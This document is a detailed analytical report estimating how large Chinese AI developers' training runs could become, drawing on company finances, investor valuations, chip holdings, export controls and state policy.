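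A 30 per cent share of sales would be a very good deal for Moonshot. If Microsoft sold $100 million of K3's output, Moonshot would receive $30 million without using any of its own chips. To make the same gross profit by serving customers itself at Z.ai's 26.4 per cent margin, it would need about $114 million in sales and would spend about $84 million of that on computing. Licensing could therefore pay for a larger run and leave more chips free to carry it out. But Moonshot has only asked for this share, and a host with the same margin as Z.ai would lose money by agreeing unless it raised its prices or served the model more cheaply, as an American cloud company with newer chips perhaps could. By November Moonshot was working with Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Nebius, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, but the terms aren't known. Ekonomim reports that Z.ai is considering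 similar arrangements.

Such a licence is easier to enforce when the model is large. Moonshot recommends connected groups of at least 64 chips for K3, so small hosting companies will struggle to offer it. Large cloud companies can, and they are the most likely to pass the revenue threshold and the easiest for Moonshot to find. A model that fits on a single server has many more potential hosts. If this reasoning is right, open weights discourage large runs less than they discourage small ones.

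Open release also brings in users who would never have signed up for a Chinese company's own service. According to Gordon, the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to build its agent, Composer 2, the delivery company DoorDash gives some of its simpler work to Kimi K2.6, and the American start-up Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate early training data. It isn't clear how much any of them paid Moonshot, but their use of its models gave it a reputation in Silicon Valley, which must help it sell subscriptions and raise money. Publication probably helps with hiring too, since researchers like to be able to show their work, but that benefit is very hard to value.

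Releasing K3's weights doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's sales much. The weights were already open when the company's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in August, though it might have earned more by keeping them closed.

Alibaba has gone back and forth on publishing the weights of its largest models. It sold access to its largest models of 2025, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, without publishing their weights, but did publish smaller Qwen models. Then in mid-August 2026 it released the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, according to a report that 晚点LatePost links to. Moonshot had released K3's weights less than three weeks earlier, which might explain the change. Once customers could download a stronger model from Moonshot, Alibaba had less to gain from keeping its own closed.

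Alibaba can also afford to give a model away because it sells the computing power needed to run it. Its AI cloud products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. That is four times the revenue of its AI labs and applications segment, which combines its model labs with the Qwen consumer and office products. But Alibaba gets much of this benefit whichever open model its customers choose. If they rent its chips to run K3, it earns money without having trained the model. Cloud sales therefore give Alibaba a good reason to want strong open models to exist, but a weaker reason to train the largest ones itself.

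### Companies that can pay from other businesses

Alibaba's AI labs and applications lost 10.5 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the September quarter, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), an article on the company's quarterly results. A run on K3's whole cluster would have added 4 to 8 per cent to that loss. Alibaba's e-commerce business earned 38.9 billion yuan ($5.8 billion) before interest, tax and amortisation in the same quarter. A run ten times as large would cost 11 to 22 per cent of that profit. So the argument that revenue is too thin to justify a very large run doesn't work for Alibaba, which could pay for a run as large as Grok 4's with little effect on its total spending.

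Alibaba's shareholders might notice its other spending, though. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that the company invested 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter, mostly in cloud infrastructure and other AI capacity, and that 34.5 billion yuan more cash left the business than came in. Its shares had fallen about 40 per cent since the start of the year. The finance chief, Toby Xu, has promised "disciplined" investment with a focus on returns. The chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028 and says the company may scale back its long-term plans for computing capacity, partly because of export controls.

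Wu also expects investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within three years. Renting out chips gives Alibaba a fairly predictable return. The cloud business made an operating profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the quarter, more than double that of a year earlier, while the AI labs and applications lost money. At Denain and Wu's assumed prices, 20,000 chips would earn $65 million to $130 million in 90 days from a tenant like Moonshot. If Alibaba used them for its own run, it would give up that income for a model that might not be the best available. This is a plausible reason for a rich company to train well below its ceiling, and it would probably still apply if Alibaba had more chips, as long as customers were waiting to rent them.

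ByteDance is harder to judge because it publishes no accounts for its AI business. It can pay for training with advertising revenue from Douyin and its other apps, and it doesn't rely on open releases, since it keeps its main Doubao models closed. LatePost reported in August that the company was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters to gain a leading position. If a model of 5 trillion parameters used 3.7 per cent of them for each token, as K3 does, it would have about 185 billion active parameters. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost roughly $47 million to $94 million. That is a small sum for a company of ByteDance's size, so the chance to take the lead could justify the run whatever Doubao earns.

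### What investors pay for

DeepSeek has never depended on revenue from its models. LatePost cites a report by The Information that the company earned about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. That puts its 2025 revenue at around $7 million. By the same formula as for K3, training V4 Pro would have cost $14 million to $27 million on rented H800s. So its pre-training probably cost at least twice what DeepSeek had earned in the previous year.

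Z.ai and MiniMax also spend far more on research than they earn. Z.ai's research and development cost 2.13 billion yuan ($318 million) in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue. MiniMax spent $297 million, two and a half times its revenue. Its spending rose 139 per cent in a year, which it attributes to cloud services for training. Investors cover the difference, so it matters what persuades them to invest.

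Moonshot is the best example of a company whose value rose with its models. Investors valued it at $4.3 billion at the end of 2025, over $20 billion in May and $35 billion after K3. The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (the headline is in Singapore dollars) says that Moonshot had aimed to raise $1 billion to $2 billion in the round after K3 and got $3.5 billion. Moonshot then started another round at a valuation of $50 billion, not counting the new money.

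K3 probably gets too much credit for Moonshot's $35 billion valuation. 钛媒体 reported on 30 June, more than two weeks before the model came out, that Moonshot was already offering shares at a valuation of $31.5 billion before new money. Adding the $3.5 billion it raised gives exactly $35 billion. K3's release therefore seems to have affected how much Moonshot raised, but not the share price. Investors may have been paying in advance for a model they had heard about, or they may have liked Moonshot's sales growth.

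The rise to $50 billion did come after K3. Investors who put in $3.5 billion get 10 per cent of the company if it is valued at $31.5 billion before the new money, but 6.5 per cent if it is valued at $50 billion. The existing owners keep the other 3.5 per cent, worth nearly $1.9 billion at the higher valuation, and the run assumed for K3 cost no more than $53 million. Even if only a tenth of the $15 billion increase from $35 billion was due to K3, the model added $1.5 billion to the company's value on paper, which is more than the estimated cost of a tenfold run. For a start-up about to raise money, a large run can be worth far more than the gross profit from the model.

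However, investors seem to value a model for how it compares with its rivals, rather than for the compute used to train it. Z.ai's market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion (about $130 billion) in June after it released GLM-5.2, a model of moderate size. If GLM-5.2's base model took the 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for GLM-5.1, pre-training cost $10 million to $20 million. Z.ai reached a far higher value than Moonshot with a much cheaper run. Still, training a larger model is one way to overtake rivals. According to Zaobao, Z.ai's shares fell back when models such as K3 raised the standard. Z.ai has since said it is working on a successor with more parameters, even though its margin has fallen and it is still losing money.

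By late November 2026 investors had become much less willing to fund Chinese AI developers. The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* reports that Z.ai's shares had fallen more than 85 per cent from their June peak and that MiniMax's were below their issue price. It also cites a Financial Times report that China's securities regulator had informally told banks to pause new listings. Moonshot still hopes to raise up to $5 billion in Hong Kong in early 2027, but market conditions could delay the sale or lower the share price. A company relying on a share sale to pay for its next model would have to reconsider its plans.

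However, most of these developers raised their money before the slump. Moonshot has closed its last private round at a valuation of about $50 billion. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash at the end of June and raised another HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) in July, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. In October DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan (about $12 billion), above its original target of 50 billion and enough to pay for a tenfold run at least nine times over. If the slump lasts, it is more likely to shrink the runs developers plan for 2028 than the ones they are preparing now.

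## What developers and the Chinese government say they are aiming for

Several Chinese developers could pay for a much larger training run than any they are known to have done. Whether they would want to depends partly on what they hope to get from AI. A company trying to build a system that outdoes people at most intellectual work has more use for a huge model than a company that wants a good-enough assistant in every phone and factory.

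### The case that China wants something different

Brookings puts most Chinese companies in the second group. It argues that they talk less than American companies about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Instead they compete on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robotaxis, delivery drones, humanoid robots and phones with assistants that can operate other apps.

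Products like these need models that respond quickly on few chips. If these products earn most of the money, training the largest possible language model is a poor use of scarce hardware. A developer could still train a huge model and distil it into small ones, but it could also distil another developer's huge model instead.

Government policy has similar aims. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's industrial policy for AI, Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to create more than $1 trillion in additional value in other industries. Brookings adds that the government's "AI Plus" initiative promotes the use of AI in scientific research, manufacturing, education and health care, and that the latest five-year plan makes "embodied AI" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) a target industry.

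These goals don't rule out very large training runs. RAND notes that China also wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, which would be hard to do with second-rate models.

A bigger problem with using this argument to forecast the largest run is that the exceptions to Brookings's rule matter more than the rule. Brookings names two, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. If nine developers out of ten want small, cheap models and the tenth wants AGI, the tenth will probably do the largest run. Brookings also seems to have written before the jump in model size in 2026, since its newest DeepSeek example is V3.2.

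### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

In July 2026, a record of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked. According to a Chinese summary, iFeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) (roughly, "Contents of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting revealed"), Liang said that DeepSeek believes in scaling and that a larger model will certainly do better. He said DeepSeek trained models of their current size because its computing power allowed nothing bigger.

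The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of selected questions and answers, quotes him as seeing "no ceiling to the scaling of language models". In iFeng's summary, Liang says that more efficient computation lets DeepSeek train larger models on the chips it has, which is a different purpose for efficiency from the one Brookings describes.

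The Low Down points out that Liang hasn't confirmed the recording. But the state-owned outlet Yicai had a transcript, and The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relays similar remarks from Yicai, including one that computing power is DeepSeek's biggest constraint. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which, if true, suggests the recording is genuine.

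A chip shortage is also a convenient explanation to give investors, because it accounts for DeepSeek trailing the Americans and gives investors a reason to put in money. But Liang was interested in AGI before he needed investors. *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* (Sun, 2025) quotes an earlier interview in which Liang complained that Chinese companies were used to letting others innovate and then making money from the results. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces a translated interview from July 2024, describes a lab focused on research into new model designs. DeepSeek had taken no outside money by January 2025, according to *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

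The Low Down reports that Liang also put about $3 billion of his own money into DeepSeek, 40 per cent of its first outside funding round of 50 billion yuan. He got shares in return, but the amount is over a hundred times what V4 Pro's pre-training would have cost on rented chips.

His claim that chips set the size of DeepSeek's models can be checked roughly. Schneider and colleagues translate notes from a closed meeting of Chinese researchers and investors in January 2025. Participants thought DeepSeek had 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and possibly 3,000 H800s, and dismissed an American executive's claim that it had 50,000 chips. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit format, roughly a third of an H800's. For a 90-day run at 30 per cent utilisation, the two estimates give very different ratios:

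| DeepSeek's chips | Ceiling (FLOP) | V4 Pro's run (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s and 3,000 H800s | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.68 |
| 50,000 Hopper chips at full speed | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.08 |

With the smaller stock, training V4 Pro and V4 Flash would together have used 86 per cent of the ceiling, so Liang's explanation would be right. DeepSeek probably had more chips by the time it trained V4, which would lower that share, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

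Liang's goals would also require much larger runs. According to iFeng, he wants to narrow the gap with the United States to six months, or even three, using a fraction of the computing power. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the follower's formula gives a run 26 per cent the size of the current frontier run for a six-month lag and 51 per cent for a three-month lag. To cut its lag from six months to three within a year, DeepSeek would have to make its runs almost ten times larger. Distillation could make each run smaller, but it wouldn't change that growth rate unless DeepSeek got more out of it each year.

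Some of Liang's other remarks make chips sound less important. He considers the next major problem to be continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its training, and told investors that exploratory research of this kind needs ideas and very few chips. He also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and that neither money nor chips limited how fast the company could produce more good data. If so, DeepSeek might benefit less from extra chips in the short term than his comments on scaling suggest.

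Liang expects AI to end up in robots, but according to ChinaTalk, he would first build AI that improves itself and then let it solve the physical problems. So even a developer whose final goal is physical uses could want a very large language model first.

### Alibaba's roadmap

Alibaba has announced the most detailed plans. On 22 September 2026, at its cloud division's annual conference, Alibaba (2026) said it was training Qwen 4 and projected that the Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series would reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres* reports that Wu presented the work as progress toward artificial superintelligence.

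Training FLOP can't be calculated from total parameters alone, so the table's estimates also depend on assumptions about the number of training tokens and the share of parameters active for each token. The estimates all assume 30 trillion tokens, and those in the first three rows use the active shares of V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

| Model | Active parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | 74 to 90 billion | 1.3 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
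| 5 trillion, same active share | 155 to 185 billion | 2.8 to 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 trillion, same active share | 310 to 370 billion | 5.6 to 6.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 trillion, same active parameters as Qwen3.8-Max | 74 to 90 billion | 1.3 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Alibaba could therefore keep its promise of a 10-trillion-parameter model with a training run that uses four times as much compute as Qwen3.8-Max's, or no more than it. Developers have been making their models sparser, so the share of parameters active for each token will probably fall somewhat, which would reduce the compute needed. Training on more tokens would increase it again.

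The hardware plans are more ambitious than the models. Alibaba says its new server, built around its own Zhenwu V900 chip, can support a cluster of up to 500,000 cards (each card carries one AI chip). The largest run in the table would need about 29,000 H200s for 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation. If a V900 were half as fast as an H200, a figure invented for illustration, the run would take 58,000 cards, or 12 per cent of a full cluster. A company with 500,000 cards that trained only the models in the table would be training models far smaller than its computing power allowed. However, 500,000 cards is the most the design can support, not an order, and mass production of the V900 isn't due to start until early 2027.

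Alibaba also wants its cloud division to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. For comparison, SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in mid-2026 and aims for over 10 in 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*). Wu justified Alibaba's target by citing demand for AI, so much of the capacity would presumably serve customers. He also acknowledged that supply chain shortages were limiting how fast Alibaba could expand, so it may miss the target.

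Diplomacy may also have influenced the announcement. Chan notes that it came days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington, and that some analysts think Chinese advances in AI give Beijing more leverage in such talks. But Alibaba holds the conference every year, so the timing could be a coincidence.

Alibaba's most informative statement came in November, when it said on a quarterly results call that it was training the next-generation Qwen on its own chips, according to Global Times. This describes work in progress, and a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads shareholders about that. The model is presumably Qwen 4, and the chips are presumably M890s or older ones, because the V900 isn't in mass production yet. It is unclear from the statement whether Alibaba is doing all of the pre-training on its own chips or only some later stages of training.

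Training its flagship model on chips it designs itself would be an achievement for Alibaba. RAND wrote in June 2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei's chips. If Alibaba succeeds, the computing power it can get will depend more on how many chips it can have manufactured and less on American rules. Wu said that extra capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of model development "more controllable", which implies that a lack of chips is disrupting it now.

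Alibaba can also improve its models without larger training runs. It says that Qwen3.8-Max improved itself over a month of automated experiments, mainly by adjusting its training and post-training, and that its Artificial Analysis score rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba's lease of 20,000 chips to Moonshot also suggests that superintelligence is not its first priority. The company seems to want larger models, but it also wants to run a profitable cloud business, and so far it has used its chips largely to serve customers.

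### ByteDance, Tencent and Z.ai

ByteDance and Z.ai also seem to want bigger models. ByteDance has reportedly held talks about a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, and Z.ai plans a larger successor model.

Tencent fits Brookings' description better, at least in its November announcements. It announced its small Hy4 flash model and said that its AI agent, WorkBuddy, had passed 10 million daily users and 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times. If Hy4 flash handled all of those tokens and only a tenth needed fresh computation, WorkBuddy would use about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day. Over 80 days, that would equal K3's entire assumed training run. Tencent may still be training a much bigger model, but serving a widely used product already takes a lot of computing power.

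### What a search for chips adds

An announcement is good evidence of a company's plans only if a company with different plans would be unlikely to make it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that a company wants a much larger training run. If 90 per cent of companies that want one would announce a bigger model, but so would 60 per cent of those that don't, an announcement raises the chance only to 60 per cent. Paying far above the market price for chips is stronger evidence. If 60 per cent of companies that want a larger run would do so, and 15 per cent of the others, seeing it raises the chance to 80 per cent. These percentages are invented, but a company that doesn't want a larger run does have more reason to announce a bigger model than to overpay for chips, because big announcements attract investors and customers whatever the company later trains.

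Moonshot's reported search for more Blackwell chips to train Kimi K4 is the best evidence of this kind. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, citing The Information, says that no single supplier had enough Blackwell chips for K3, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies, and its engineers tuned the connections between separate data centres. This effort suggests that Moonshot would not have been satisfied with a smaller model. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Semafor and Chen, 2026) carries the same story but also relies on The Information, so the two articles don't independently confirm it.

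According to Stan, documents that Bloomberg saw value the disputed contract to rent 32 B300 servers in China at 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $250,000 per chip. Bloomberg estimates that this is about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. Moonshot says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor. If the documents are accurate, Moonshot wanted scarce advanced chips badly enough to pay this price for a few hundred of them.

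But a company can badly need chips for purposes other than training. In November, Moonshot was also reportedly seeking remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe, which *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes as using a loophole in American law. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says Moonshot was mainly interested in capacity for serving models, though it also asked about training clusters.

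Extra serving capacity could help K4 indirectly by freeing chips elsewhere for training. The gain may be small, though, because Moonshot already seems to keep its better chips for training where it can. Asianet Newsable says Moonshot relies heavily on the much slower H20s to run K3 for its users.

To get chips, DeepSeek may now accept a legal and political risk that it once avoided. Participants in the January 2025 meeting believed that it took compliance seriously and had bought no chips in breach of export controls. But in the leaked minutes, Liang says that larger Chinese companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk. DeepSeek also plans to build large computing clusters of its own, The Standard reports.

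So Moonshot and DeepSeek probably do want larger runs than they can carry out today, but if they had many more chips, they might not use all of them for one run. According to the notes from the January 2025 meeting, a company with 100,000 chips faces a critical choice between leading and following, because leading costs much more and following is more efficient. Moonshot's reported cluster is a fifth of that size, so it may not have had to choose yet.

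### What the state could change

The government could make the country's largest training run much larger without adding any chips to the national stock. Moonshot's reported cluster of 20,000 chips is about 1 per cent of that stock, which is roughly two million H100-equivalents. If the state put a tenth of the stock behind one project, and the chips worked together as well as Moonshot's, the maximum compute for a 90-day run would rise tenfold to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's run. In practice, much of the stock is incompatible or in the wrong place, so the state would need to assemble chips that can work together.

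There are some signs that China is pooling computing power, but they don't suggest that it is for a single giant training run. RAND describes a National Integrated Computing Network that would combine resources from public and private data centres. Such a network can help many users find spare capacity, which is much easier than training one model on chips in distant buildings. The state also subsidises computing through vouchers, which presumably spreads chips across more users. RAND calls the allocation of AI chips to Chinese companies inefficient.

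Liang similarly complained to investors that China's resources are spread thin because it has far too many companies building foundation models (the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents), while the United States has perhaps three. He also said that the government wouldn't give DeepSeek "a single cent". ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, since Liang wanted to assure investors that he would manage their money carefully. But Huawei reportedly allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. If Beijing had picked DeepSeek for a national project, it would surely have given the company higher priority for chips.

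The government may be getting more involved. HK01's *梁文鋒揚言不希望DeepSeek成下一間騰訊式企業 冀能實現AGI*, a Hong Kong report on Liang's remarks, cites Bloomberg's account that Beijing has begun to treat DeepSeek and other frontier developers as national assets. Beijing would protect them and eventually turn their services into exports, as it once did with steelworks and shipyards. That could bring developers more chips, but serving export customers would also take a great deal of computing power. HK01 reports that a standard task costs 2 cents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $2.75 on Claude Fable 5. That price advantage may look more useful to an export planner than the world's largest training run.

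There is stronger evidence that the state puts other goals ahead of large training runs. Brookings says that when the United States relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. Beijing has also discouraged companies from using H20s, although customers reportedly wait up to six months for large servers with Chinese chips. If the government had wanted the biggest possible model soon, it would have let developers buy every H200 they could. It evidently prefers to build a domestic chip industry, even if its developers have less computing power for some years.

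This policy reduces the computing power available to developers, so a forecast based on the chips they can actually get already includes its effect. It doesn't show that the government would stop a developer from using those chips for one large training run. Promoting AI in factories, schools and hospitals could indirectly prevent such a run, because serving each new user takes computing power.

Pooling could also happen without the state. Liang expects competition to leave only three or four serious Chinese developers. If four of eight equally equipped companies dropped out and the other four split their chips evenly, each survivor would have twice as many. The largest training run could then double, even if each company's largest run stayed the same fraction of what its chips allow.

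## From a national stock of chips to one training run

Estimates of China's computing power run to millions of chips, but the best-documented Chinese frontier run used about 20,000 at most. A forecaster who starts from the national total has to lower it several times before it describes one run:

largest run = national stock × one developer's share × part fit for large-scale training × part free of serving and experiments × speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

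ChinaTalk estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This is more than the roughly two million implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, mainly because it includes about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. If all 2.8 million were used for one training run for 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 6.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

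Kimi K3's assumed training run was about 340 times smaller than one the whole national stock of chips could support. Moonshot's reported cluster is a 140th of that stock, and K3's ratio of 0.41 accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.4. Most of the gap therefore comes from the division of chips among many organisations, and much less from how Moonshot used its own.

The starting figure of 2.8 million is uncertain. A second ChinaTalk analysis reached the same figure by adding up the work that Chinese chips do, but it assumes that only 20 per cent of the chips China has ever bought are in use at any given moment. Assuming 10 per cent gives 5.6 million, and assuming 30 per cent gives 1.9 million, so the two estimates may agree by chance.

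### The largest developer's share

The few holdings with public figures are small.

| Holder | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's reported cluster | 20,000 H200s | 20,000 | 0.7% |
| Meituan's training cluster | Over 50,000 Chinese chips, probably Ascend 910Bs | About 17,000 | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek's allocation from Huawei | 16,000 Ascend 950s | About 8,000 | 0.3% |
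| Huawei's Horinger data centre | Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs | 81,000 | 2.9% |

In June 2026 Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. On paper, that gave Meituan nearly as much training hardware as Moonshot. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and finds Meituan's claim technically plausible, although nobody outside the company can verify it.

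Other companies are doing the same. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three well-known companies from other parts of the tech industry that now build their own language models, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, suggest that provinces subsidise local companies because each wants its own champion. They also found start-ups such as DeepSeek and MiniMax hiring for their own data centres. These data centres could spread the chips across more companies, because a start-up will probably keep the chips it owns, while a cloud company can lease the same chips to whichever developer wants them most.

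ByteDance and Alibaba surely hold much larger shares than anyone in the table, but there are no reliable counts. The leading American developer's share of its own country's computing power is a rough guide. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put that developer's share of the world's AI computing power at 10 to 15 per cent, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found about 75 per cent of the capacity they recorded in the United States. Together, these figures imply that the developer holds 13 to 20 per cent of the American total. The 75 per cent is approximate because Pilz and colleagues' data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Given how many Chinese companies compete for chips, 10 per cent of China's total seems a reasonable middle estimate for the largest Chinese developer, with 5 and 20 per cent both quite possible.

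### Chips that can train a large model

ChinaTalk divides the stock by where the chips came from:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Use in a large run |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | Nearly half are H20s, which suit serving |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | Mostly strong Nvidia chips, but without Nvidia's support |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | Several incompatible makes |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | Often strong chips, in many separate places |

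The chips inside China best suited to a large training run are the smuggled ones and about 116,000 legally imported H800s, which together make up a fifth of the total. ChinaTalk says communication delays probably rule out the rented chips for large-scale training. Delays would hamper a run split between Malaysia and Beijing, but a developer that rents a whole cluster can do the entire run inside it, and it hardly matters how far away its engineers are. Including all the rented chips would raise the suitable share to 56 per cent. The true share is probably between these two figures, because many rented clusters are small.

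*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. In June 2026 Wu and colleagues guessed that developers still rarely used Chinese-made chips to pre-train large models, though they often used them for serving. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

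LongCat is evidence that this is changing, as is Alibaba's statement that it is training the next Qwen on its own chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes a podcast interview in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues more broadly that AI is a parallel computing problem, so China could simply use four or ten times as many weaker chips. Meituan did roughly that. But each extra chip adds communication and can fail, so ten chips that are each a tenth as fast don't quite replace one faster chip.

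A middle estimate of 50 per cent seems fair for the next few years. A forecaster who starts from a cluster that has already trained a large model, such as Moonshot's, shouldn't make this deduction.

### Chips that serve customers or run experiments

Three days after K3's launch in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand was close to its capacity. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote, according to The Korea Times. Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. Many users had noticed that K3 ran more slowly than the top American models.

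The episode shows that serving and development compete for chips. K3's training run was already over, so the new customers were competing with whatever Moonshot wanted to do next. Moonshot turned customers away instead of moving every chip to serving, which could mean that it was protecting its research or that it had no suitable chips left to move. Demand for a new model also peaks just after release, so a company could time its next big run for a quieter month.

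Experiments take a large share too. Denain and Wu measured how much of MiniMax's, Z.ai's and OpenAI's spending on research compute went to final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used for the models each of these two companies released, converted it to dollars and compared the result with the disclosed spending. They matched each year's spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later, because companies pay for computing some months before a release. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate for 2024.

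| Company | Spending on research compute | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

So OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs, MiniMax $32 million and Z.ai $27 million.

These estimates are very uncertain. Denain and Wu had to assume chip prices and utilisation, and their article puts utilisation in reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 per cent in one place and 1 to 10 per cent in another. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12 per cent, but that is too low because the research spending still includes work on video. Z.ai's figure covers only computing that it bought from other companies. Final runs probably account for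 a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

The shares are also easy to misuse. Suppose a developer has 10,000 research chips all year and puts 6,000 of them into a 60-day final run. The run uses 360,000 of the year's 3.65 million chip-days, or just under 10 per cent, even though it occupies 60 per cent of the chips while it lasts. A forecaster who calculates a 90-day ceiling and then multiplies it by 10 per cent deducts the other nine months twice, because the ceiling already excludes them.

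A 90-day run on every research chip would take about 25 per cent of a year's chip-days. If each company had done all its final training in one 90-day run, OpenAI would have used 39 per cent of its research chips, Z.ai 50 per cent and MiniMax, excluding its video models, about the same. But each company's total covers several models. If the largest run took half of the total, it used 20 to 25 per cent of the computing power that all the research chips could supply in 90 days, before any deduction for chips that serve customers.

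OpenAI has the lowest share of the three, so a low share for final runs isn't unique to Chinese companies. Denain and Wu expected followers to have higher shares because they can skip experiments that the leaders have already done. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it. Cunningham's estimates for Huawei's chips also imply that the final run takes a small part of the total. He thinks 27,000 Ascend 950s could do a K3-sized run in 90 days, but that the whole programme behind such a model would need 50,000 to 100,000 for much of a year. If "much of a year" means 300 days, the final run takes 8 to 16 per cent of the programme's chip time.

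A developer can postpone some experiments during its most important run, so more of its chips are free for that run than the yearly shares suggest. Half seems a plausible middle estimate for the share left after serving and experiments, but little direct evidence supports it. Multiplying the result by K3's ratio would count other work twice, because that ratio already includes the chips that Moonshot kept for it.

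### Run length and utilisation

Cunningham calculates that Meituan's LongCat run needed only about 33 days on the full cluster. That is 37 per cent of what the same chips could do in 90 days, close to K3's ratio. ChinaTalk assumes that Chinese training clusters spend about four months a year on training and the rest idle or serving customers. Those four months cover all of a developer's runs, so the largest run may be shorter.

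A developer that badly wanted a bigger model could train it for up to about nine months, but a company that must release something every six months can't easily wait that long. A typical length of 120 days for the largest Chinese training run in 2028 allows for runs becoming somewhat longer.

Utilisation depends on the chips. Cunningham's assumptions for Huawei's hardware give 12 to 22 per cent once lost time is included, while Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for Nvidia's H800. Utilisation strongly affects how long a run takes. Cunningham estimates that training K3 on 50,000 Ascend 950s would take 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. He thinks 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could do it in about five days.

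A middle value of 25 per cent, which includes time lost to failures, suits a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. Also halving the H100-equivalents of the Chinese chips to reflect their poor performance in training would mostly count the same loss twice.

### What published projections already include

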